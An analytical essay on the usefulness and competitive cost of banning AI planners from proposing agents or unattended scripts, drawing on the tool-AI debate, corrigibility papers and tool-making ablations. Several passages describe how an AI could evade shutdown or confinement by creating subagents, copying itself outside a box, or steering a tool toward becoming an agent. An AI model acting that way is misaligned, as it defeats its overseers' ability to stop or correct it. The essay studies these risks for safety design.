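# The competitive cost of forbidding AI planners from building autonomous components

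## What the ban forbids and how its cost can be measured

A planner is an AI system that produces a plan for reaching a goal, which people or other software then carry out. Route-finding software is a narrow example. The LessWrong wiki entry *Tool AI* says that Holden Karnofsky illustrated the idea with Google Maps, which computes and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. Systems that only inform or advise, and leave every action to people, are called tool AI, though some writers expect them to face pressure to become agents.

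The safety case for a planner is that nothing happens until somebody decides to act on its plan. Some plans undo this safeguard by creating something that then acts on its own. For example, a planner asked how to keep a website correct may propose a program that checks the site every night, or an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Once people have followed that advice, the program or agent keeps acting whether or not anyone consults the planner again. An autonomous component is anything in a plan that keeps acting without the planner or a person directing each step. The ban forbids planners from proposing plans that create such components.

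### The subagent problem

Concern about subagents (agents that another AI system starts and hands part of its task to) predates today's language models. Stuart Armstrong (2015) argued in *The subagent problem is really hard* that giving an AI an off switch is trivial, and that designers can even motivate it to let people press the switch, but that switching it off achieves little if it has already created subagents. Subagents also defeat other limits. An AI restricted to a fixed number of computer cycles can use a few of them to create a subagent without that restriction, and an AI in a sealed box can stay there while it arranges for a copy of itself outside.

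Armstrong had in mind an AI that acts and has its own reasons to get around its limits. A planner only proposes plans, so people would have to build the subagent for it, and they can refuse. This makes the problem milder but doesn't eliminate it, because people consult planners to avoid working out every step themselves, and they may give a monitoring service at step 31 of a 40-step plan no more attention than step 30.

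A ban on subagents requires a definition of them, which Armstrong thought was almost impossible to give. It is unclear whether a corporation counts as a subagent, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best attempt was to look for things that react and plan. For example, a meteor on course for Earth would normally have a large effect on the future, so anything that would act to divert it is an agent. But Armstrong saw that an AI under such a rule would build subagents that do not react in the telltale way. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, a follow-up from January 2016, he argued more generally that an imperfect definition is an excuse to build a subagent just outside it.

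The ban still lacks a definition of what counts as building an autonomous component. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) constructs goals under which an AI agent accepts correction and shutdown, and extends these goals to cover any agents that the AI agent creates. The extension assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. Hudson leaves a full account of which actions create agents "beyond the scope" of the work and suggests, as a stopgap, that training a neural network on an uncorrectable goal should count as one.

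Hudson's approach, the main alternative to a ban, lets the system build subagents provided that they too obey shutdown commands. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adopts the same condition. Hudson proves that extending this requirement to subagents does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a correction. But the theorem measures performance by a goal that already includes a penalty for creating uncorrectable agents, so it does not count any value lost by giving those agents up.

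### Three versions of the ban

Much of the disagreement about what a ban would cost comes from people picturing different bans. Three are worth keeping apart.

1. The narrow ban: no agents. A plan may still include scripts, which are programs that carry out fixed steps when run, with no AI model deciding what comes next.
2. The middle ban: no agents, and no scripts that run unattended. A script is acceptable if a person starts it each time and looks at the result.
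3. The wide ban: no code or automation at all. Every step is something a person does.

The wide ban is close to one of Armstrong's own suggestions, which was to limit an AI's outputs to a set from which nobody could make a subagent.

The narrow ban applies to components with agency, and the middle ban also applies to those with autonomy. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which a system runs without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it works in the background all day. The middle ban therefore covers the nightly script, which makes no decisions but runs on its own.

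Even the narrow ban needs a definition of an agent, and the many existing definitions disagree about what counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list seven from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, includes anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, so it would cover a thermostat. A definition from 2023 would exclude the thermostat because it requires behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, with a motion-sensitive light switch near the bottom and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room a little higher. Their view is probably the most accurate and the hardest to use in a rule.

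*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers the most exact test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat and its designers together are one, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a script that a planner wrote fails the test alone, but the script together with a planner that rewrites it every week may pass. A narrow ban that examines components one at a time would miss the pair.

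Some cases near the lines:

A spreadsheet formula recalculates when somebody changes a cell. The narrow and middle bans allow it. Put the same formula in an online sheet that fetches prices every hour and emails the buyers, and it runs unattended. The wide ban, on a strict reading, removes both, along with most office work, so in practice it would have to spare software that people already use and forbid only new automation. The European Union already has an official line in this area. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from its AI Act software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons". Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system?*, count Excel formulas among the exclusions, and the National Law Review adds manually programmed scripts. A script by an AI planner fits awkwardly: no natural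 person defined its rules, yet it infers nothing when it runs. (The Act regulates AI systems in general; proposals to prohibit agents by law go further.)

A scheduled job may be a script or an agent, but who can stop it matters most for Armstrong's purposes. The AI developer Anthropic sells scheduled tasks for its coding agent, Claude Code. They run on Anthropic's servers and keep working when the user's laptop is closed, but the owner of a company account can turn the feature off, which also stops existing tasks. Anthropic also offers a loop that repeats an instruction only while a session stays open. A script on a forgotten server has no such off switch and doesn't stop when a session ends. The middle ban would nevertheless remove both Anthropic's scheduled tasks and the forgotten script.

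All three bans allow the plan "Hire someone to keep the pages up to date" because it involves only people, but the contractor could then start an agent to do the work. If the planner budgeted too few hours for a human to do the work by hand, it has in effect proposed an agent through an intermediary. Extending the ban to foreseeable automation would close this large loophole, but it would also rule out a good deal of ordinary hiring.

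### The product pages

A hypothetical firm with 10,000 product pages asks an AI planner how to keep them accurate. All figures here are invented. Each working day, 100 pages become inaccurate, 80 because a price or stock level changed in the firm's database and 20 because a supplier changed something that someone has to read to notice, such as a safety notice. Staff time costs $30 an hour, and each inaccurate page costs the firm $2 per working day in refunds and lost sales.

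Clerks need three minutes to check a page, so a full pass through the 10,000 pages takes 500 hours. If they complete a pass every ten working days, they spend 250 hours a week checking, and an error remains for an average of five working days. With 100 new errors a day, an average of 100 × 5 = 500 pages are wrong at any moment.

A nightly script compares each page with the database and corrects it. It fixes the 80 database errors after half a day on average but cannot detect the other 20. Clerks still look for those, spending half as much time on each page. Including five hours of upkeep, the labour takes 130 hours a week, and 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 5 = 140 pages are wrong at any moment. A clerk could also start the same script each morning and review its changes, which would take another five hours a week.

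A monitoring agent reads everything daily, including the suppliers' notices. It corrects all 100 errors after half a day on average but adds five mistakes of its own each day, which reviewers take four days to find. That makes 70 wrong pages (100 × 0.5 + 5 × 4). The agent needs 20 hours of review and $500 of computing a week.

| Plan | Staff hours per week | Average delay | Pages wrong at any moment | Total cost per week | Versions that allow it |
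|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 250 | 5 days | 500 | $12,500 | All three |
| Script, started by a clerk | 135 | 1.4 days | 140 | $5,450 | Narrow, middle |
| Nightly script | 130 | 1.4 days | 140 | $5,300 | Narrow |
| Monitoring agent | 20 | 0.5 days (4 for its own mistakes) | 70 | $1,800 | None |

The narrow ban forbids the agent but allows the nightly script, which costs the firm $3,500 a week more than the agent would. The middle ban also forbids running the script automatically, but a clerk can start it by hand, so the weekly loss rises only to $3,650. The wide ban leaves the firm with only its clerks, and the weekly loss rises to $10,700.

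These proportions depend on the job. Corrections can wait until morning in this example, but the middle ban would be ruinous for a bank that has to block stolen cards immediately. The proportions also depend on the mix of errors. If 80 of the 100 daily errors needed reading and 20 came from the database, the cost of the narrow ban would rise from $3,500 to $6,200 a week, because the script would catch so few of them.

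The agent in the example is an ordinary one. Anthropic suggests, as one use for scheduled tasks, a weekly run that checks recent code changes, flags documentation they have made out of date and drafts corrections for an editor. Users can describe such a task in a chat and have Claude create it.

### Gross, net and competitive cost

The example compares the best plan of all with the best plan that each ban permits. In general:

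usefulness cost = V(best plan overall) − V(best permitted plan)

The cost of the ban is the value of the plan a planner would produce without it, minus the value of the best plan it can find under it. Value here means value to whoever asked for the plan. The best plan under the ban is often much better than the original plan with the autonomous component removed. If a planner always found the best plan, the cost could never be negative. Real planners don't, so a ban might occasionally help one by steering it away from a complicated plan that would have failed.

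Research on fair algorithms uses the same comparison. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines the price of a fairness rule as 1 − (value of the best fair policy ÷ value of the best policy), in the worst case over all problems. In the one-step version of the model, that price can come arbitrarily close to 1, a total loss. The worst case for any ban on automation is surely near 1 too, given jobs like the bank's, so a worst-case figure is a poor guide to how much value the ban loses in ordinary use. The average over the requests people actually make would be more informative, but nobody knows what share of those requests resemble the product pages.

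Usefulness cost as defined is a gross cost. Net cost subtracts the harm that the ban avoids. Suppose that in any week the monitoring agent has a 1 in 100 chance of wrecking prices across the whole site, at a loss of $200,000, and that the script has no such risk. The expected harm is $2,000 a week, so the net cost of the narrow ban falls from $3,500 to $1,500. If the chance is 1 in 50, the net cost is −$500, and the firm is better off with the ban. (V already includes the agent's five routine mistakes a day, so subtracting them as avoided harm would count them twice.) Experiments can measure gross cost, but calculating net cost also requires the probability of rare disasters, which is a guess for the ones Armstrong feared. Much of that harm would also fall on people other than the firm, so the firm has little reason to subtract it.

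Competitive cost is what a developer or state loses to rivals because it accepts the ban and they do not. If every planner complied with the narrow ban, the firm with the product pages would still lose $3,500 a week, but no developer would lose a customer because of the ban. If one rival planner did not comply, the firm would gain by switching to it as long as the extra fee was below $3,500 a week.

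*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while working at OpenAI, describes how the first kind of cost turns into the second. If a safer model performs worse at some task, which Leike calls a "performance tax", customers who care about that task move to a competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where switching is easy. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he noted that the products differed in other ways.

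Leike would measure the tax by the extra computing a safer model needs to match a less safe one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure works poorly for the ban because extra computing can't make a clerk read faster under the wide ban, though it may help a planner find a better permitted plan.

How much a given loss matters also depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date, meaning how soon a system is ready. A ban on certain proposals should hardly change what a planner costs to build or when it is ready, so it would mainly reduce performance. That would hurt most where rivals win by having the best advice, and least in a race to be first.

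### What a test would look like

No published study appears to have tested the ban itself by giving one planner the same requests with and without it and comparing the plans. The closest study, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), is only loosely related. It gave 11 models 100 requests for advice on investment, study, careers and startups that didn't mention AI. AI appeared in 75% of the resulting top-five lists, usually in first place, but as a field to study or invest in. Researchers have yet to measure how often planners propose automation when nobody asks for it, and how much better those plans are.

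Existing methods could measure the ban's effect. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) measures how the value of plans changes when a planner's specification changes, using the paired difference on problems where both specifications lead to a finished plan. The ban could be added as one more line in the specification. However, pairing drops every problem for which the restricted planner finds no plan, and those are the problems where the ban does the most harm. In that study, Gemini 3.6 Flash delivered plans for 66% of problems under the initial specification and 94% under the reference one, so the gap in completion rates can be large. A test of the ban would have to report the completion rates as well as the paired difference.

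Measuring the ban's cost would require comparing the same model with and without the ban. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines the cost of safety training as the usefulness lost on harmless requests, and compares each model with a version that has not had the training, so that it doesn't attribute weaknesses to the training that were there before.

Researchers have run many ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system and measure the change in performance. For example, experimenters can prevent an AI agent from writing its own scripts or starting subagents during a programming task. These results are relevant to the ban, but they concern components that a system uses in its own work, while the ban concerns components that it recommends to others.

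An ablation that takes away an agent's scripts may understate what the ban would cost a firm. When an agent loses its script, the same model does the work directly in seconds or minutes, whereas a firm has to use clerks, who are slower and more expensive. The tasks in ablations also typically end within hours, while a script that a firm runs every night brings in money for years.

Other differences between an ablation and a ban make the ban look more costly than it is. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which it cannot. A planner under a ban knows the rule and can look for the next-best plan. An ablation may instead remove a part from a system that its designers built around that part, and then some of the measured loss comes from the system having no chance to adapt. A firm that receives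 the clerks' plan can also write the nightly script itself, which would recover most of the value but bring back the unattended component that the middle ban was meant to prevent.

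## The argument that restricted planners will be outperformed

Long before language models could plan, writers on AI safety were arguing about whether restricted systems could compete. They were debating tool AI, and mostly whether an AI should carry out its own plans. The ban on autonomous components instead restricts what the plans contain. Some of the old arguments are stronger against this ban than they were against tool AI, and others hardly apply.

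### From displaying a plan to building an agent

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which splits an AI's work into two steps. The AI first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instructions for execution, and Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software allows this. He expected a generally intelligent tool to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

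This scheme doesn't limit what A can be. If A creates an autonomous component, whoever follows the plan restores the execution step that Karnofsky removed. A commenter on his original critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, pointed out that most of the benefit of a very capable planner would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute preferred the term "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". That term excludes a system that rewrites itself, but it still allows a system to recommend that people build another one.

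In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could find would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A good plan makes effective use of the controller's resources, which include money, energy, influence and the AI itself, and the AI is an unusually effective resource. The plan need not say openly that it creates an agent. It might copy the AI's software into an agent as a side effect of something else, or arrange for people to consult the AI constantly and always take its advice.

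One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do one thing and stop would stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" does not prevent the AI from suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. The ban blocks such plans when they create something, but even the wide ban allows constant consultation, because a person takes every step.

"Almost any goal" is probably too strong. The argument works well for goals that need attention over months, such as keeping product pages accurate, but someone who wants a diagnosis or a proof needs only the answer. Armstrong himself said that the result certainly holds in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalises. Where it holds, the ban reduces usefulness more for more capable planners, because the forbidden plan uses the planner's ability every day and a permitted plan uses it only once.

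Users can build autonomous components without any advice from the AI. In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, a system administrator described the usual course of automation, in which people write a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible, often as a daemon (a program that runs in the background). The administrator had learned from long experience and many errors how to keep such programs from making a mess, but they still caused surprises. People advised by a planner under the ban would have the same habit of automating.

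### People as the slow step

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is that customers want to be driven to their destination rather than given good directions, and have no use for excellent advice about a share price that will last only a few microseconds. Every step that a tool leaves to a person is therefore a drawback that a rival can remove by selling an agent.

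A tool AI that isn't under the ban can partly avoid this disadvantage. If users ask how to trade faster, it can recommend a trading program, and those who install it get much of what an agent would have given them. The ban prevents this, so the economic argument is stronger against a planner under the ban than against an ordinary tool AI.

Gwern measures the loss with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far a process speeds up when only part of it does. Let s be the share of the original time taken by steps that stay as they were, here the ones that people must still do, and let k be how many times faster the rest runs. Then:

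overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

Take a job that used to need 100 hours, of which people must still do 20. If software does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours and runs 3.6 times faster than before. At a hundred times faster it takes 20.8 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. No software can push the speed-up beyond 5, because the 20 hours remain. A competitor without the ban might let software do those 20 hours as well:

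| Speed of the software | Time with the human steps | Overall speed-up | Time with no human steps | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28 hours | 3.6 | 10 hours | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 20.8 hours | 4.8 | 1 hour | 20.8 |
| 1,000 times | 20.08 hours | just under 5 | 6 minutes | 200.8 |

The ratio equals 1 + s(k − 1), so the restricted firm's relative disadvantage grows without limit as the software improves. But dropping the human steps never saves more than 20 hours per job. It saves 18 hours at tenfold speed and 19.8 at a hundredfold.

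The figure that matters depends on the work. A firm that does the job once a month loses at most 20 hours of labour, or $600 at the $30 hourly wage in the product-pages example. A firm with a thousand separate jobs can hire more people, so it loses money but not time. The ratio is decisive where each result determines the next step, as in trading or software research, because a rival completes twenty rounds while the restricted firm completes one. This assumes that software can do the part people do as fast and as well as it does the rest. If people keep that 20% because software is bad at it, the last two columns overstate the restricted firm's disadvantage.

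The share s also depends on the version of the ban. A clerk who only has to start a script each morning and review its changes adds little work, but under the wide ban s is close to 1. The share also includes time spent waiting for a person. If a need arises at midnight and the clerk arrives at eight, the human step takes eight hours, even if the clerk only has to press a button.

Gwern notes that if a person accounts for half the delay in each high-frequency trading decision, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast as it is now. Human steps also introduce errors. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some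 as trivial as a misclick. People in advanced chess now mainly prepare openings before the game. The ban would reverse these roles, so that the AI prepares and people make the moves.

Human steps can also become a formality. Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps. The middle ban has the same weakness, because a clerk who approves eighty corrections every morning without reading them still satisfies it. The firm then gets nearly all the speed of an unattended script and nearly all of its risk.

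Gwern allowed that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to remain. Developers' behavior has matched this expectation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. This is good evidence that customers value agents, but weaker evidence of how many would stop using a planner that never recommended one.

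In 2012, Karnofsky responded to a version of the economic argument, that developers would build agents to outrace other teams. He didn't deny that some might, but he replied that they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply accepts that forgoing agents puts developers at a competitive disadvantage, and relies on enforcement to keep them from building unsafe ones anyway.

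### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at thinking. Systems learn and infer more efficiently when they can choose what to do next, and this holds at every level. A neural network does better if it can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, and it wastes less computing if it can spend longer on hard cases. During training, it learns faster from well-chosen examples than from random ones.

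A system that can choose its examples may need far fewer of them. Suppose it must locate, to within one part in a thousand, the point on a line where the answer changes from no to yes. With random examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it chooses each example to halve the remaining interval, it needs about 10. Gwern cites this kind of result, but only for a toy problem, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

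AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the most familiar case. It first reached professional strength by learning to predict human players' moves, which Gwern counts as training a tool. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Most of this has no bearing on the ban, which restricts what a planner proposes rather than how it is built. A planner may attend selectively to its input, choose its own training data and play millions of simulated games, and still propose a plan in which people carry out every step. The ban therefore permits kinds of agency that would disqualify a system as a tool in Gwern's sense.

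The argument does apply to plans that have to learn as they go. Suppose a firm wants to know which of ten versions of a web page sells best. An adaptive program can send more visitors to the promising versions as results come in. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more for adaptive designs over ones that treat every option equally. Under the middle ban, a person has to start each adjustment, so the firm might make one a day instead of one per visitor. It would probably still get a good part of the gain, since the first few adjustments remove the worst versions.

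A developer that accepts the ban may also lose useful training data. Automated components produce records of what worked, and a developer can train its next planner on these records. People who carry out a plan by hand report back slowly, if at all. Nobody seems to have measured how much the records help, but if they matter as much as self-play did for AlphaGo, a developer that accepts the ban would fall further behind with each generation of planners.

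Karnofsky answered the problem of data by saying that a tool treats its data as fixed and, if more would help, explains to people why and how to collect it. He added that developers could later drop particular steps of human review, one domain at a time, once those steps had proved reliable. The ban could likewise be relaxed with experience, perhaps starting with unattended scripts that only gather information.

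### The superset proof

Gwern's essay also contains a short proof that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can choose to take no action except communicating, which makes it equivalent to a tool, and it can do better than a tool whenever other actions would help.

The same reasoning applies directly to plans. Let F be the set of all feasible plans and B the set that the ban permits. Every plan in B is also in F, so the best plan in F is at least as good as the best in B:

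max V(p) over all p in F ≥ max V(p) over all p in B

This is correct, but it doesn't show how much usefulness a restricted planner loses. The proof applies equally to a rule against plans that break the law, which can cost a firm a fortune, and to a rule against plans that start on a Tuesday, which costs almost nothing. Gwern notes that the inequality allows for equality, so a reader could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

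The proof also assumes that the system chooses well among its options. Gwern says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Real planners may not meet these conditions. In another invented example, a manual plan is worth $100, while an automated plan is worth $120 half the time and $60 the other half.

A planner that can tell when automation will work uses it only then and earns $110 on average, so the ban costs $10. A planner that cannot tell, but knows that automation earns $90 on average, chooses the manual plan anyway, so the ban costs nothing. An overconfident planner that expects $120 every time always chooses automation and earns $90 on average, so the ban saves its users $10.

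Only the planner's judgement differs across the three cases. A planner that picks whatever looks best will tend to pick options it has overrated, so extra options can do harm. In some experiments, adding agents has lowered performance. Better planners should make fewer of these mistakes, so the ban would sometimes help weak planners and would do the most harm to strong ones.

### Replies from specialisation and separation

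In a reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak described tools and agents as specialists that complement each other. In Barak's picture, most of a system's intelligence comes from a very large model trained to predict text without taking actions. Developers then add a light adapter that turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Barak called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and put its share of the computing at 99.9% for models like GPT-3.5. Barak's reason was that a system can't practically take 3.6 trillion training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one.

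The 99.9% figure describes an early generation of chatbots. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, so the division is now less lopsided. Barak's reply still weakens the claim that a system has to be an agent to become intelligent, but he didn't intend it to rebut the economic argument. He accepted that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that a world restricted to tools would not get the same economic benefits.

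Eric Drexler is more optimistic about tools. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that general intelligence could take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services. In Gwern's summary, Drexler recognises the benefits of agency and the spread of reinforcement learning but still expects AI tools for narrow domains to win economically. For the product pages, one service might read suppliers' notices, another compare prices, and a third draft corrections. None of them would need to pursue the firm's goals as a whole.

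If Drexler is right, the narrow ban puts planners at little disadvantage, because the best plan would rarely contain a general agent. The middle ban would still put them at a large disadvantage, since the services are valuable largely because they run without supervision. It is also difficult to define an agent, because a planner that connects enough narrow services, so that each one's output starts the next, may have built an agent from parts that all pass inspection.

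Owen Cotton-Barratt and co-authors questioned the assumption that the parts of an agent have to come together. They split agency into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan, and pointed out that people often divide these among themselves. For example, a doctor treating a patient in a coma follows the patient's wishes and supplies everything else, and an adviser plans how to reach a client's goal. An AI could likewise provide useful plans without having goals of its own, although they thought developers might find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals.

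This answers the objection that a capable planner must be an agent, but it leaves the size of the competitive cost open, as the authors acknowledged. They said the cost would depend on factors including the effort of passing goals and context between parts, and whether buyers value a system whose parts they can inspect and replace separately.

The scheme also clarifies what the ban prohibits. The parts of a divided agent need something to connect them, called scaffolding. Under the ban, a person may pass the plan from the planner to the tools, but the planner may not recommend a program that does this, because the result would be an agent with a safe planner inside it.

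### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for a powerful AI without agency, called Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. The system keeps no memory between queries and has no goals. Its intended uses are speeding up scientific research, checking the proposed actions of other AI systems, and helping to find out whether superintelligent agents can be made safe.

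They acknowledge that an AI without agency could not do many of the tasks that people do. They also expect competition between companies and between countries to favor more autonomous systems, and think only global coordination can prevent this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI without agents.

Bengio et al. use scientific research to try to show that the competitive disadvantage is small. The Scientist AI holds several competing theories and proposes experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right. People then carry out or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. This directly answers Gwern's argument about intelligence, because the system still chooses what to learn from and only has to wait for people to run the experiments.

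Waiting for a person matters less when the experiment itself takes longer. If a laboratory test runs for five days and a technician needs an hour to set it up, automating the setup would save less than 1% of the time. If a simulation runs for ten seconds and a person needs a minute to start it, the human step makes each round seven times longer. The argument that restricting planners causes little delay is therefore strong for drug trials and field studies but weak for research on software, including AI.

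The Scientist AI design also shows how little separates a system that answers questions from an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answers, and feed the results into the next question. They add that just asking for action plans could bring back the risks that come with goals, because choosing the most promising plan resembles maximising a reward. Choosing plans is a planner's main job, so it is already closer to an agent than the Scientist AI is meant to be. The ban would at least stop the planner from recommending that users set up this kind of loop.

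Scientist AI would also take extra work to develop. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most safety-by-design approaches either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. According to the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, its methods remain untested at the scale of those models. The ban has an advantage here because a developer could impose it on an ordinary model.

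In later work on Scientist AI, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the predictor free of goals but lets surrounding code supply whatever agency the system needs. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of particular harms, and the code blocks any answer or action that raises the risk too far. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch and may do so only if the predicted consequences fall within safety thresholds.

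This approach would require components to pass a risk assessment instead of banning them. A planner could propose the nightly script, and the firm would pay for the assessment instead of a clerk every morning. This would recover most of the usefulness that the middle ban gives up, if the predictor can foresee what a component will do over months of running alone. The 2026 proof doesn't settle whether it can. The proof bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, under stated assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave out the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

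## Experiments that remove scripts and self-made tools

We can predict from the theoretical arguments that a restricted planner will lose something, but not how much. Ablations that stop AI agents from writing and running programs, or from saving them as tools, can measure part of the loss.

Most of these results apply to the wide ban. Even the middle ban allows a script that someone starts and checks, and the agents in these experiments use their scripts in much the same way. They start a script, wait for it to finish and read the result.

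### What a script adds

Suppose an agent has to change one field in each of 500 customer records (the figures are invented). Without a script, it handles the records one at a time, and at every step the model rereads the conversation so far. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes. If each record adds 200 tokens to the conversation, the model reads 200 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last:

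200 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 25,050,000 tokens

A script that loops through the records takes a few hundred tokens to write. AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently read, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens, but still large.

The script also treats every record the same way. If the model processes the records one by one and gets one in a thousand wrong, its chance of finishing all 500 without a mistake is 0.999^500, or about 61%. A faulty script may get all 500 wrong, but checking a few records will usually reveal the problem.

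Scripts can also keep results outside the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent can save 10,000 records to a file, filter them there and read only the dozen that matter. Recursive Language Models, a method for handling very long texts, relies on this.

A clerk who follows a planner's advice has no context window and can keep a spreadsheet open, so storage matters less under the ban than in the experiments. Exact repetition and low cost per item matter more when the alternative to a script is a clerk.

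### Agents that make their own tools

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that starts with only a command line and can write scripts to use as tools. After every step, a message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. The paper compared it with the same agent without the instructions about tools, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in existing software. On a random 50 of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76% with tool-making and 62% without. On all 500, the scores were 75.4% and 70.6%. The 4.8-point difference is the better estimate, because the gap in the smaller sample came from only seven tasks. Tool-making raised the average cost of a task from $0.56 to $0.68.

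Many of the tools were simple. The standard command for replacing text gives no warning when the text isn't there, so an agent can treat a file as corrected when it hasn't changed. Agents wrote editing tools that printed a warning, and search tools that skipped irrelevant folders and stopped after 20 matches, which saved space in the context window.

The agent without tool-making still had its command line and could run any code. The 4.8 points therefore measure the value of encouraging an agent to make tools, which is much less than the value of being able to run code. They may overstate even that. On the 50 tasks, an agent that received the instructions at the start but no reminders made nearly as many tools (2.9 per task instead of 3.3) but solved only 64%. Most of the gain came with the reminders, which may help simply by making the model stop and review its work.

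Xia and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from making their own tools. The weakest model they tried, GPT-5 Nano, got stuck in loops when asked to make tools, and its score on the 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14%. But on all 500 tasks, the gain was 3.2 points for GPT-5 Mini, 3.4 for GPT-5 and 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best performer of the group. Among the models that could make tools, then, the gain did not clearly grow with ability. This is weak evidence against the view that the ban will hurt the best planners most, because writing a search tool uses very little of what a strong planner can do.

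In *OpenSage*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed more. The OpenSage software lets a model create its own tools and subagents as it works. They tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in which the agent must write an input that triggers each flaw. An OpenSage agent running GPT-5 solved 60.2% of the tasks. OpenHands, a widely used alternative, solved 39.4% with the same model at a higher reasoning setting, but the two systems differ in many ways.

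Li and colleagues ran ablations on 300 of the tasks. Replacing the whole tool system with a plain terminal caused what they describe as a substantial drop in score. Removing the self-generated agents as well lowered the score further, which isolates the agents' contribution. In a separate test, they kept the tools but stopped the agent from creating subagents for parts of a task. The agent's history then overflowed the context window more often, and forced summaries rose from 6.4 to 13.1 per task, with details lost each time.

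The drop from losing the tool system is harder to interpret. The agent could still run scripts from a plain terminal, so the drop doesn't measure their value. Removing the system took away both the agent's ability to make tools and a professional kit of debuggers, code analysers and fuzzers (programs that bombard software with odd inputs until it crashes). The agent made 39 tools across the 300 tasks, about one for every eight tasks, so the kit probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues didn't test the kit and the tool-making separately, because the agent builds new tools on top of the existing ones and can't use the kit without the software that manages it.

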